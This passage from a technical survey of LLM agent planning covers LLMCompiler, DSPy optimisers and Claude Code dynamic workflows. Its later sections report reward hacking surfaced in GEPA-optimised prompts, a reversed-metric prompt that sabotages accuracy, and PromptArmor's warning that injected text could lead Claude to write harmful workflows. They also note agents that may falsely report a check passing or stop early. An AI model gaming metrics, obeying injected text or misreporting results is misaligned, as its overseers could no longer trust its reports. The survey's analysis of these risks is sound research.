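Kim and colleagues ran their main experiments in late 2023, with GPT-3.5 on the first two benchmarks in the table, GPT-4 Turbo on ParallelQA and GPT-4 on the Game of 24. They compared LLMCompiler with ReAct and with OpenAI's parallel function calling, then a new feature that let a model request several independent tool calls in one reply. Each reply can request only the calls that are ready to start, so a question that needs several searches, then sums, then a comparison takes three model calls to request the steps that LLMCompiler plans in one.

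| Benchmark | Baseline | OpenAI parallel calling | LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions comparing two things) | ReAct: 62.5%, 7.1 s | 62.1%, 4.4 s | 62.0%, 4.0 s |
| Movie Recommendation (500 questions, eight searches each) | ReAct: 72.5%, 20.5 s | 77.0%, 7.4 s | 77.1%, 5.5 s |
| ParallelQA (113 questions) | ReAct: 89.1%, 35.9 s | 87.3%, 19.3 s | 89.4%, 16.7 s |
| Game of 24 (100 puzzles) | Tree of Thoughts: 74.0%, 241.2 s | Not tested | 75.3%, 83.6 s |

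LLMCompiler was also cheaper than ReAct and OpenAI's parallel function calling. Per thousand questions on HotpotQA, LLMCompiler cost $1.47, ReAct $5.00 and OpenAI's feature $2.66. In the same order, the costs were $3.04, $20.46 and $6.14 on Movie Recommendation, and $103, $480 and $260 on ParallelQA. On HotpotQA and Movie Recommendation, the ReAct prompt included extra instructions against repeating calls and stopping early.

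Accuracy mostly stayed the same. LLMCompiler was slightly less accurate than ReAct on HotpotQA. Its lead on ParallelQA was only one correct answer over three runs of 113 questions, and its lead on the Game of 24 was also too small to mean much.

Movie Recommendation is the exception. Each question requires information about eight films, but in about 85% of cases ReAct without the extra instructions stopped before looking them all up. LLMCompiler completed all eight searches in 99%. OpenAI's feature was just as accurate, so the gain didn't require a dependency graph. It probably came from requesting all the searches before seeing any results, so the model no longer had to decide when to stop, which it had been doing badly.

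The weaker open model LLaMA-2 70B gained more, with its accuracy on ParallelQA rising from 59.6% with ReAct to 68.1% with LLMCompiler. With ReAct, it had repeated the same calls in about a fifth of the questions.

LLMCompiler also did well on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy the item that best fits a description. It opened all ten search results before a model chose one, whereas ReAct tended to choose after seeing too few. With GPT-4, LLMCompiler succeeded in 55.6% of tasks and ReAct in 35.2%, though ReAct was faster (19.9 seconds against 26.7). The paper's largest reported speedup, a factor of 101.7, is over a slow tree-search method on this benchmark.

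Across the three ParallelQA runs with GPT-4 Turbo, LLMCompiler gave 36 wrong answers. Kim and colleagues attribute 8% of them to the planner, 64% to the executor and 28% to the final model call. The math tool often picked the wrong figure or mishandled units, and the final model sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from correct data. Most errors occurred in decisions that the graph did not fix. The planner's task was easy, though, because it was given five worked examples and the questions followed a limited set of patterns.

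KAIJU's speed depended heavily on how it planned. Guerin and Guerin tested three ways of planning on ten complex queries, and these averaged 9.5, 18.9 and 33.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 for ReAct.

### Broken graphs and wrong graphs

A program must be able to read a graph to run it. *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) checked plans for industrial maintenance before running them. Its checker requires consecutive step numbers, dependencies that refer only to earlier steps, agent names from a permitted list, and equal numbers of tasks, agents, dependencies and expected outputs. Five models each wrote 141 plans. The share that passed was 2% for GPT-OSS-120B, 70% for Llama 4 Maverick, 75% for Mistral Small, 94% for Granite 4 Small and 98% for Mistral Medium.

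The models could then use a list of errors to revise their plans. Llama and Granite reached 100%, GPT-OSS rose only to 17%, and the two Mistral models didn't improve. These figures mainly measure how well a model follows a strict format, since a plan with a misnumbered step may still be sensible.

*GNNVerifier* (2026) distinguishes several ways a readable graph can be wrong. The planner can choose the wrong tool or leave out a necessary one. It can connect an output to an input that doesn't accept it, which a check of data types will catch. It can also make a connection that is technically possible but doesn't fit the request. In the market-cap plan, swapping $1 and $2 would produce such an error, since both are valid inputs but the division would be inverted. The few planner errors that Kim and colleagues found included wrong placeholders of this kind. The paper's verifier uses a neural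 network that examines the whole graph, and after its corrections the plans had fewer errors of all these types.

Plans are hard to judge by inspection, though. Under the strictest score in *Beyond ReAct* (2025), a plan counts as correct only if all its tools and connections match a reference graph, so a different graph that also worked would fail. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that agents completed more of their subgoals with plans written after some exploration than with the first plans, even though the later plans matched human plans less closely. Oota and colleagues had a model rate plans for the household game ALFWorld and found almost no relation between a plan's rating and whether the agent succeeded (all correlations below 0.19).

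Ozaki and Patel also let models stop a run early. One model predicts the outcome of the first few steps, and another judges whether that outcome would be enough to answer the user. Over 261 requests, this reduced the number of executed steps from 1,061 to 623, and the average share of steps rated as accomplished rose from 64% to 71%. The graph then only limits which steps can run, and the models decide when to stop. Ozaki and Patel suggest that their system may also cut steps that would have served as safeguards. In 95 matched runs, missing or incorrect verification remained common, at 47% compared with 51% for the original system.

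### How well models replan

Guan, Yin and Shen (2026), in *ParaRecover*, tested replanning directly. They gave models a partly completed graph that contained errors, along with the tool results, and asked for a diagnosis and a new graph. The prompt let the models add, delete or change any task that had not yet run, but required them to leave completed tasks alone.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 69 out of 100 on the easier cases and 67 on the harder ones. Most models scored lowest on the quality of the new plan, but every model eventually completed about 89–95% of the tasks, often inefficiently. In one run, a task returned nothing because a parameter had the wrong type. The model misidentified an earlier task as the cause and restarted the workflow, so the job took 18 rounds instead of 6. The smallest open model tested, Qwen3-8B, also wrote invalid graphs in 10–13% of cases.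 The tool results were simulated and a language model did most of the scoring, though its scores matched human annotators' about 81% of the time.

A model also has to detect a failure before it can replan. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks built from chains and graphs of tool calls, in which selected tools fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when every tool worked. It completed 49% when a tool returned an error message once and then recovered, and about 6% when a tool returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a negative stock count. A warning in the prompt that tools might fail raised completion to 76% with error messages and 25–28% with wrong results, so the model could often recover once warned. Larger models were better at recovering, but recovery improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task success did.

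An agent that lacks some facts must also choose how far ahead to plan. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents fetch a coin from a known room without knowing how the rooms were connected. Some agents planned only with the connections they had observed. Others guessed the missing ones, planned the whole route and replanned when a move failed. Both groups solved about the same number of problems. With accurate statistics about typical layouts, the guessing agents needed about 40% fewer model calls. Without those statistics, they saved few calls and made many more failed moves. The guessing agents also treated a connection that existed in 83% of layouts as almost certain. Planning far ahead and replanning after failures therefore makes more sense when the guesses are good and a failed action does no harm.

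Oota and colleagues compared fixed plans with plans the agent could revise after every step, using three models on four benchmarks. The revisable plans did better in 7 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. DeepSeek-V4 benefited on all four benchmarks, but Qwen3.6 benefited only on ALFWorld. On a set of software repair problems, Qwen3.6 solved 30% with a fixed plan and 24% when it could revise the plan.

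## What does compiling a DSPy program fix?

ReWOO and LLMCompiler have a model write a new graph for each request. With DSPy, a programmer writes one program for all requests, and an optimiser then compiles it. The optimiser does this by running the program on examples and adjusting the prompts of its model calls to get better scores. This differs from the usual meaning of compiling in programming, which is translating code for a machine.

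### A short retrieval program

Khattab and colleagues illustrate DSPy with a program that answers questions from a collection of documents. Slightly shortened and with different names, it reads:

```
class AnswerFromDocuments(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        self.search = dspy.Retrieve(k=3)
        self.write_answer = dspy.ChainOfThought("context, question -> answer")

    def forward(self, question):
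        found = self.search(question)
        return self.write_answer(question=question, context=found.passages)
```

The text `"context, question -> answer"` is a signature. It names the inputs and outputs of a model call and can include an instruction. DSPy builds the prompt from the field names, so a programmer can request a translation by writing only `english_document -> french_translation`.

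A module turns a signature into a function. The simplest, `Predict`, formats the prompt, calls the model once and splits the reply into the output fields. `ChainOfThought` adds a field in which the model reasons before it answers. An optimiser can change settings in each of these modules, including the instructions, the model the module calls and the demonstrations (worked examples in the prompt).

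The programmer declares the modules in `__init__`, where the optimiser can find them, according to DSPy's documentation. The programmer then writes the steps in `forward` as ordinary Python. In this program, `forward` fetches three passages and gives them to one model call, so the graph is a chain of two nodes.

### From training runs to demonstrations

To compile the program, the programmer chooses an optimiser (called a teleprompter in the 2023 paper) and supplies training examples and a metric that scores the output. BootstrapFewShot is one of the simplest optimisers. Given a training example with the question "What is the capital of France?" and the answer "Paris", it runs the whole program on the question and records each module's inputs and outputs. It then applies the metric, for instance whether the answer matches exactly. If the program answered "Paris", the record of the model call,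 with its passages, question, reasoning and answer, can become a demonstration in later prompts. If not, the optimiser discards the record. It can also try again with more randomness, or collect records from a stronger "teacher" program.

The programmer needs to supply only final answers, because the runs generate the intermediate outputs. But the metric then checks only the final answer of each run. If the retrieved passages were irrelevant and the model produced the right answer from its training, the run would still pass, and later calls would be given an example that ignores the passages. Khattab and colleagues also give a stricter metric, which requires the answer to appear in one of the passages. Compiling the same code with each metric can produce different prompts, and so different behaviour.

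Other optimisers build on this one. BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch tries several sets of demonstrations and keeps the set with the best validation score. BootstrapFinetune trains the model's weights on the records instead of putting the records in the prompt.

### Which decisions compiling changes

None of these optimisers edits `forward`. The table applies the list of decisions to the retrieval program.

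| Decision | In the program as written | What these optimisers change |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations occur, in what order, and when to stop | Fixed: one search, then one model call | Nothing |
| Which output feeds which input | Fixed | Nothing |
| The values of the arguments | Fixed: three passages, with the user's question as the search query. Open: what the passages contain | The instructions and demonstrations sent with them |
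| Which branch the run takes, and how often a loop repeats | No branches or loops | Nothing |
| Which tools an agent node uses | No agent node | Nothing |
| What the model call says, and so the final answer | Open | Which replies are likely |

Compiling therefore fixes the text around the decisions that the models still make during the run. It doesn't necessarily fix the graph of calls in advance, because `forward` may contain loops and conditions. Khattab and colleagues call this "define-by-run", a term from neural-network libraries for building a computation's graph as the code executes.

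A fact-checking program on DSPy's home page shows the difference. Rewritten as a plain loop, its steps are:

```
def forward(self, article):
    listed = self.find(article=article).claims
    verdicts = []
    for claim in listed:
        verdicts.append(self.verify(source=article, claim=claim))
    return verdicts
```

One model call lists the claims in an article, and a separate call checks each one. An article with three listed claims takes four calls, and one with thirty takes 31. The first call determines how many checks run, and no call checks a claim that it leaves out. The 2023 paper's program for multi-hop questions, which require facts from several pages, instead contains the line `for hop in range(2)`, so it always searches twice.

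### Types, and the one-line change from `Predict` to `ReAct`

The home page also has a signature for sorting support tickets, and several modules that can run it. In shorthand, the signature and two of the modules are:

```
triage = "ticket -> urgency: Literal['low', 'high'], team: str"

classify = dspy.Predict(triage)
classify = dspy.ReAct(triage, tools=[search])
```

The type of `urgency` allows only two values, so the code that follows can branch on it without handling "fairly urgent". A model may still choose the wrong value and mark a serious outage "low". `team` can be any text, including the name of a team that doesn't exist.

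The types also don't limit how a module produces its outputs. With `Predict`, the model reads the ticket and fills in the two fields. With `ReAct`, the same line of the program runs a ReAct loop of up to 20 rounds by default. According to DSPy's source code, the model can call only tools on the programmer's list, but it can pass them any named arguments. After the loop, the model reads the whole record in one more call and fills in `urgency` and `team`.

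The surrounding code doesn't change, since it receives the same two fields. But one model call has become up to 21, with a tool call in each of the first 20 rounds. If the list included a tool for issuing refunds, the module could issue several before it returned "low", and the output type would not include them. A reviewer therefore has to read the module's name and its tool list as well as the signature.

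DSPy's *Built-in module variants* describes modules that leave other decisions until the run. `BestOfN` runs a module up to N times and stops early if a result scores high enough on a scoring function. `Refine` does the same but has a model write advice between attempts. In both, the programmer sets the maximum number of attempts, and the scores determine how many occur. In `ProgramOfThought`, a model writes Python to compute the answer and can rewrite the code after an error, with three attempts by default.

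`RLM`, short for "recursive language model", is the most open of these. DSPy credits the method to Zhang, Kraska and Khattab. DSPy's *RLM* presents it as a way to handle inputs too long or messy for one prompt. The inputs are stored as variables in a Python session, and the model sees only their names, types, lengths and a short preview. It writes code to examine them, reads the output and writes more code. The code can also call a language model. For instance, to find a clause in a thousand contracts, the model could write a loop that searches for a keyword and sends only the matching passages to a cheaper model.

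By default, `RLM` allows 20 turns and 50 inner model calls. It checks the final outputs against the declared types and sends any errors back to the model. As with `ReAct`, a programmer can substitute it for `Predict` by changing one line. Inside that node of the programmer's graph, a model then writes another graph piece by piece, after seeing earlier results.

### The 2023 experiments

Khattab and colleagues report that compiling raised the scores of simple programs using GPT-3.5 from 33% to 82% on mathematics problems and from 32% to 46% on multi-hop questions. Neither pair of scores comes from a single program measured before and after compiling.

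The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, with 200 for training, 300 for development and about 1,300 for the final test. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy on the development problems. An ensemble runs several compiled copies of a program and takes a majority vote.

| Program | No examples | Eight random examples | Bootstrapped demonstrations | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that gives the answer | 24.0% | 33.1% | 44.0%, or 64.7% after a second round | 62.7% |
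| One call that reasons first | 50.0% | 63.0% | 80.3% | 88.3% |
| Five attempts, then a call that compares them | 65.0% | 71.7% | 83.0% | 86.7% |

The 33% matches the score of the first program with random examples, and the 82% is the test score of an ensemble of the second program. Part of the gain therefore comes from a reasoning step that the programmer chose to add. Compiling still helped a great deal, since bootstrapping alone raised the second program's score on the development problems from 63.0% to 80.3%. But the optimiser had used those problems to choose the demonstrations. On the test problems, the same compiled program scored 72.9%, about the same as with human-written reasoning examples (72.4%).

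In the multi-hop experiment, a program that never searched scored the 32%, and an ensemble of the program with two searches scored the 46% on half of the test questions. A fair comparison here gives almost the same gain. On the test, the two-search program scored 31.2% with random examples, 39.6% with bootstrapped demonstrations and 45.6% as an ensemble.

The fixed loop of two searches also beat DSPy's `ReAct` module, which could choose when to search and when to stop. On the development questions, the two-search program scored 48.7% after one round of bootstrapping, and `ReAct` scored 39.0% after two. The comparison isn't exact, because the two-search program fetched three passages per search and `ReAct` fetched only one.

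Khattab and colleagues inspected the compiled prompts for the first mathematics program and found that the demonstrations let the model reason inside the `answer` field. The metric allowed this because it checked only the last number in the field. The signature still named the field `answer`, but a later node that expected a bare number would have received the reasoning as well.

### Prompts that the programmer didn't write

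Newer optimisers also write instructions. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPRO, which generates candidate instructions based on the program and its data. It tests combinations of instructions and demonstrations on small batches, and fits a statistical model to the scores to guide the search. With Llama3-8B, MIPRO beat other optimisers on five of seven programs, by as much as 13% in accuracy.

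GEPA, which DSPy now includes, has a language model learn from the program's mistakes. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program as Φ = (M, C, X, Y), where M is its modules, C its control flow, and X and Y the forms of its inputs and outputs. Each module has a prompt π and model weights θ. An optimiser may change only the prompts and weights, to maximise the average score:

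```
maximise over (Π, Θ):   E[ μ( Φ(x; Π, Θ), m ) ]
```

Π and Θ stand for all the prompts and weights, μ is the metric, x is an input, and m is the information needed to score it, such as the correct answer. C is not among the things to optimise, and GEPA doesn't change the weights either.

GEPA starts with simple prompts and revises them in cycles. In each cycle, it runs the program on a few training examples and picks one module. A language model reads that module's prompt, the record of the runs, the scores and any written feedback, and proposes a new prompt. If the program does better on the same examples with the new prompt, GEPA scores the revised program on a validation set and adds it to a pool. So that the search doesn't keep revising only one early success, the next cycle usually starts from a program that scored best on at least one validation example, even if its average was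 poor.

In one multi-hop program, the module that writes the second search query started with a one-sentence prompt to write a query given the question and a summary. The final prompt had several sections, with instructions to search for what the first search had missed and not to rephrase the question. In its example, the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, so the query should target the region.

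With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score over six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO. On HotpotQA, the score rose from 38 to 69. With the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changed the model's weights, reached about 49 and used 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. Reinforcement learning did better than GEPA on one benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems (38% against 32%).

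Someone who approved the program before compiling hasn't read any of this text, which can include instructions for exploiting the metric. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA with three metrics that rewarded the wrong behaviour. One metric rewarded the model for following hints to wrong answers, which appeared in half of a set of multiple-choice questions. The optimised prompts often described the exploit in plain language. When another model removed those passages, cheating fell and performance on the intended task improved.

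This result was obtained with help that a reviewer may not have. In most runs, the optimiser was explicitly asked to look for exploits, and the model that cleaned up the prompts was told which exploit to remove. Still, the prompts revealed the cheating more reliably than did the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning on the same flawed metrics.

A prompt can look harmless and still make a model perform badly. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the metric so that GEPA searched for additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt kept the correct instructions but added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that people can inspect a prompt but may not foresee the effect of a small change in wording. Reviewers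 therefore need to read and test the compiled program after each compilation.

### Optimisers that rewrite the graph

DSPy already had one optimiser that altered control flow in 2023. It built an ensemble, replacing a program with several parallel copies and a vote. An experimental module called `Flex` now allows much larger changes. According to DSPy's *Flex*, GEPA can rewrite the module's entire source code, including how many model calls it makes and what it does in plain Python.

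DSPy's documentation gives the example of adding up an invoice. The module begins as one model call that reads the invoice and returns the total. GEPA could replace this with a call that extracts only quantities and prices, followed by a line of Python that does the arithmetic. GEPA would make this change to the graph before deployment. The programmer can read the new code before using it, and the code stays the same from one request to the next. It runs in a sandbox and, by default, can make at most 100 calls to its modules per run.

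The metric then shapes the graph as well as the prompts. One metric in the documentation gives 1 point for a correct total and subtracts 0.15 for every model call, with a minimum of zero. A program that makes three calls and is always right scores 0.55. A program that makes one call and is right 70% of the time averages 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 0.60, so the optimiser would rank it higher. The documentation advises keeping the penalty small relative to correctness, but given these scores, 0.15 already seems too large for some tasks.

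The GEPA project also offers a tool that evolves whole DSPy programs, including their signatures and control flow. According to the project page, the tool raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 67% to 93%.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) had already searched over graphs outside DSPy in *AFlow*. They criticised DSPy for requiring a person to set up the workflow first. AFlow represents each workflow as code. It varies the prompts and the code that connects the calls, but keeps the model, its randomness setting and the output format constant. It can also insert ready-made building blocks, such as one that reviews and revises an answer or one that combines several answers.

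The search starts from a nearly blank program. In each round, AFlow picks an earlier workflow, and a language model edits it after reading which past edits helped or hurt. AFlow then runs the new workflow five times on validation problems and records the result. It chooses the workflow to edit from the best so far and the original blank one, with probability

```
P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max))
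```

Here n is the number of workflows to choose from, s_i is the score of workflow i and s_max is the best score. The first term gives every workflow the same probability, and the second gives more to workflows with higher scores. With λ at 0.2, the first term contributes a fifth of the total probability, so the search sometimes returns to a weaker design.

After 20 rounds, AFlow's workflows running on GPT-4o-mini averaged 80.3 over six benchmarks, compared with 72.8 for a single direct call, 76.0 for the best hand-designed method, and 67.2 for ADAS, an earlier automatic search. (The abstract's 5.7% improvement over hand-designed methods is relative; the absolute gain is 4.3 points.) The gain over a direct call was large on MBPP, a set of programming problems (83.4 against 71.8), and very small on GSM8K (93.5 against 92.7). Extra nodes could also lower accuracy, as they did in one GSM8K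 round when AFlow added a review step that changed answers without reasoning about them.

A search of this kind isn't very expensive. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* puts the cost of one AFlow run, which returned a Python script, at about 44 US dollars. More recently, *FlowScout* (2026) used records of earlier tasks to guide a search over graphs that contain both tool calls and model calls.

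The best graph also depends on the models that run in it. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the workflow AFlow found using GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7 with that model. The workflow it found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 94.7 with DeepSeek but only 90.8 with GPT-4o-mini, slightly below the 91.6 of the best hand-designed methods. A team that replaces the model in a compiled program may therefore need to repeat the search, even if the code still runs unchanged.

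## What stays fixed when a script calls whole agents?

In DSPy, changing one word can turn a model call into an agent. In the JavaScript programs that Claude writes for Claude Code's dynamic workflows, nearly every node is a subagent, an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands.

### The audit script, line by line

Anthropic's documentation includes a short script that checks a web application for route handlers, the functions that answer web requests, that forget to verify who is asking. With different names and a shortened schema, it reads:

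```
const listing = await agent("List the .ts files in src/routes/.",
    { schema: { files: [string] } })

const reports = await pipeline(listing.files, path =>
    agent(`Look for missing authentication checks in ${path}.`))

return reports.filter(Boolean)
```

The first statement calls `agent()`, which starts one subagent with the given prompt, and waits for its result. The script can't list the folder itself because the runtime gives it no access to files or the command line. The schema, a machine-checked description of the reply's form, requires a `files` field that contains a list of strings.

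The second statement passes that list to `pipeline()`, which starts one subagent for each file and puts the file's path in that subagent's prompt. By default, up to 16 agents run at once. A third function, `parallel()`, which isn't used here, starts several agents together, and the script continues only after all of them have finished.

The script's last line drops empty results and returns the rest. A result is empty if the user stopped the agent or the agent failed permanently. If 3 of 40 audits failed, the script would return 37 reports without naming the 3 unchecked files. A better script would return those names too. Claude Code's built-in research workflow, by contrast, lists a claim as unverified when its checker fails.

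| Decision | In the audit script |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of step occur, and in what order | Fixed: one listing, then the audits |
| How many agents the script starts | Open: one, plus one for each file in the first agent's reply |
| The wording of the prompts | Fixed, except for the file's path |
| Which file each audit is about | Open: the first agent's reply supplies the path |
| What an agent reads, runs and edits, and when it stops | Open, within its permissions |
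| When the run ends | Fixed: after the last audit |
| What the reports contain | Open |

### Graphs whose size depends on an answer

As in DSPy's fact-checking program, the first reply determines how many calls follow, so the script starts n + 1 agents for n files. If that reply is an empty list, which the schema allows, the run ends with no reports, and a hurried user might take that to mean there are no problems.

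Some scripts start several agents at more than one stage. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the instructions Claude receives for writing such scripts. In one example, one agent looks for bugs, another looks for performance problems, and a separate agent tries to refute each finding. If the two reviewers report a and b findings, the run has 2 + a + b agents. A reviewer that reports thirty trivial findings therefore adds thirty agents to the run. If a reviewer wrongly reports no findings, the script starts no agent to check its work.

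Loops also leave the count open. One documented request is to keep fixing a program until its type checker passes or two rounds bring no progress. The script encodes this stopping rule exactly, but it can't run the type checker. An agent has to run the checker and report the result, so an agent that wrongly reports a pass would end the loop.

Unlike LLMCompiler, these scripts don't replan. A script can run more copies of a step it already contains in response to a result, but it can't add a new kind of step. Because each step is a whole agent, this limits the run less than it would if each step were a single search.

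The runtime lets a run start at most 1,000 agents, and one `pipeline()` or `parallel()` call accepts at most 4,096 items. Claude also receives a non-binding guideline for workflow size, by default fewer than 10 agents on most plans. The audit script would exceed it on a project with 40 route files, though a reader couldn't tell that from the script alone. Once a run schedules more than 25 agents, or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens, Claude Code normally displays a warning but doesn't pause. Users can set a firmer limit by asking for a token budget, according to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026).

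Users can't give a workflow new input while it runs. It pauses only when an agent needs permission for an action or the account reaches its usage limit. Anthropic therefore advises people who want to approve each stage to run each one as a separate workflow. In the audit example, the first workflow would return the list of files, which the user could correct and pass to a second workflow. The number of audits and what each one covers would then be fixed before the second run began.

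### What a user sees before the run

In the command-line version, the approval prompt shows the planned phases and lets the user start the run, read the raw script or cancel. The phases are only titles, such as "Review" and "Verify", that Claude writes to group the agents, and they don't include the agents' prompts or the stopping rules. The desktop app shows the workflow's name, the phases and a caution about token use.

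Whether the prompt appears at all depends on the permission mode, the session's general setting for when Claude must ask before acting.

| Permission mode | Approval before a workflow starts |
|---|---|
| Manual, or accepting edits automatically | Every time, unless the user has waived it for that named workflow in that project |
| Auto, in which a second model reviews actions | At the first launch only |
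| Auto, with the ultracode setting on | None |
| Bypassing permissions | None |
| Running without a user present (`claude -p` or the Agent SDK) | No prompt, but permission rules can still block the launch |

Ultracode makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task. The security firm PromptArmor points out in *What is the risk of Claude Dynamic Workflows?* that the single approval in auto mode covers every later workflow in any project. Anthropic recommends auto mode for workflows, so a user who follows that advice may approve one script and never be asked to approve another.

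The raw script shows the pattern of calls, the fixed text of the prompts, the loops and their stopping rules, and any models assigned to particular steps. Someone reading the audit script before the run can confirm that every listed file gets its own agent, but can't see the list or the commands the agents will run, because neither exists yet. Approving the script doesn't approve those commands, which go through the session's usual permission checks one by one.

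A person approving a script also can't assume that Claude wrote it before reading anything untrusted. The ReWOO planner saw only the task and its standing instructions, whereas Claude may write a workflow in the middle of a session, after reading web pages or other people's code. PromptArmor warns that hostile text could lead Claude to write a harmful script. Before version 2.1.210 of Claude Code, outside text could even trigger a workflow directly, if a relayed comment on a code change contained the word "ultracode". The word now triggers a workflow only when a person types it.

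### What each agent may do

The agents' permissions come mainly from the session. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, if the session bypasses permissions, accepts edits automatically or runs in auto mode, every subagent runs in that same mode, even if its own definition sets a stricter one. If the session is in manual mode, the definition's setting usually applies. The same audit script can therefore be much riskier in one session than in another.

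Each audit agent is prompted only to look for missing checks, but nothing in the script stops it from rewriting the file. Subagents run in the background by default. Unless its definition restricts its tools, a background subagent can edit files, run commands, browse the web and use connected services. It can't ask the user questions or start another workflow. It can start further subagents, up to a nesting limit, so the audit may run more than n + 1 agents.

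Anthropic's documentation once wrongly stated that workflow subagents ran in the permission mode that accepts edits, whatever the session's mode. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* reports a test of version 2.1.168, from around June 2026, in which the subagents inherited the session's mode. Someone who relied on the documentation when approving a workflow could have given hundreds of agents more freedom than intended. The current documentation describes this inheritance.

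Anthropic states that a user's deny rules, which forbid particular tools or commands, apply in every mode, even when the session bypasses permissions. In auto mode, the reviewing model doesn't treat the prompt a script passes to an agent as a request from the user. If a script tells an agent to delete a folder, that instruction therefore doesn't count as the user's consent.

In practice, scripts may rely on much weaker limits. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), researchers had Claude write workflows for translating scientific code. They report that only prompt instructions enforced one workflow's limits on tools, the command line and interaction between agents. Claude Code offers stricter controls, so this may reflect the workflow's design more than what the product allows.

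Models that set permissions for other agents also tend to grant too much access. In *ClawArena-Team*, Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models as managers of a fixed team of subagents, in 41 scenarios from fields such as law and medicine. The managers chose which tools and folders each subagent could use, and they could write scripts with the same three functions as in Claude Code. Even with the best manager, Claude Fable 5, subagents opened on average only 49% of the files they had access to. Some of the unopened files may have been reasonable to share, since a manager can't know exactly what a subagent will need. But the scenarios included irrelevant decoy folders, and Xiong and colleagues found that broader access didn't help the managers complete more tasks.

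### Schemas, retries and reruns

When a call has a schema, Claude Code checks the subagent's reply against it, and the call fails if the output is still invalid after five attempts. Claude Code also won't start an agent if it can prove that the schema contradicts itself. These checks and retries enforce the reply's format but don't make its content more accurate. In the audit script, they ensure that `pipeline()` receives a list, but any strings in it will pass, including paths to files that don't exist.

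If an agent's output stops arriving, the agent restarts from its original prompt, up to five times. Each new attempt starts without the history of earlier ones, but any files they changed stay changed. One node in the graph can therefore act on the project several times. If all six attempts stall, the effect depends on the script. The listing agent's failure would end the audit run with an error, while a failed audit inside `pipeline()` would leave an empty result.

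A user can also stop a run and relaunch it. When they do, agents that had already finished return their saved results. This works because the script makes the same calls when it receives the same results. To preserve this behavior, the runtime blocks scripts from using random numbers or the current time. A ReAct loop, by contrast, could choose a different action on a second run even with the same observations.

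Relaunching can still repeat finished work. Suppose a script starts agents A, B, C and D in that order, and B fails. On relaunch, A's saved result is reused, but B, C and D all run again, even if C and D had finished. For an audit, this only uses extra tokens, but agents that post comments or send messages could do so twice.

### LLM-as-Code

In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division of labour as a general way to build agents. The program controls loops, branches, the order of steps and when to stop, and it calls a model only where the task needs judgement or writing. The programmer marks a Python function as "agentic" and describes its purpose, inputs and output. When the program calls the function, the runtime turns that description into a prompt and converts the model's reply into the declared type.

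For an open-ended task such as looking for security problems in code, the program runs a bounded loop. In outline, it could be:

```
for step in range(max_steps):
    action = choose_next(findings)     # a model call
    findings += run(action)
    if passes_checks(findings):        # ordinary code
        break
```

The model chooses each action, but it can't exceed the step limit or declare the job finished on its own. The program can run the check itself, whereas the script in Claude Code's type-checking workflow depends on an agent to report the result.

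The call graph takes shape during the run. The program can ask a model which stage should come next and branch on the answer, and the function it then calls may contain further model calls. Qi and colleagues contrast this with LangGraph, a framework in which a programmer declares the nodes and edges beforehand, and with DSPy. The contrast with DSPy is overstated, because a DSPy program can also loop over a list that a model has written, as the fact-checking program does, and its graph then grows during the run.

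Their main argument is that errors accumulate. If a model decides correctly what to do next 99% of the time, it gets 50 decisions in a row right with probability 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61, and 100 in a row with probability 0.37. A `for` loop doesn't make such errors. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent can't recover from them, but an agent in a ReAct loop sometimes corrects its errors. Mistakes in the remaining model calls still accumulate. And when a model writes the plan, as in Claude Code, the program carries out even a bad plan as written. Qi and colleagues themselves make this point against planning in advance.

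The design also keeps prompts short. Each model call's prompt includes the calls that led to it and a brief summary of each finished side branch. Qi and colleagues therefore say that prompt length depends on how deeply calls are nested, not on how many steps have run. This is only roughly true, since a function that has called 40 reviewers has 40 summaries in its prompt.

Qi and colleagues tested an agent for operating a computer on three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent succeeded on 86.8% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, the same model scored 72.1% with a limit of 100 steps, and the best competing system scored 80.4%. The gap can't all be credited to moving control into code, because the leaderboard systems also used different prompts and tools, and Qi and colleagues didn't test their own agent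 with the model in charge of the loop. The step limits may not be comparable either, if one step of the coded loop includes several model calls. They also built a pipeline that does research overnight, but they give no scores for it.

### Why plans moved into code, and whether it helps

Anthropic gives three reasons for workflows, all failures it has observed when Claude plans and works in a single long conversation. Claude may stop early, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own findings when asked to check them. It can also lose track of the original instructions, especially after summarising the conversation to save space.

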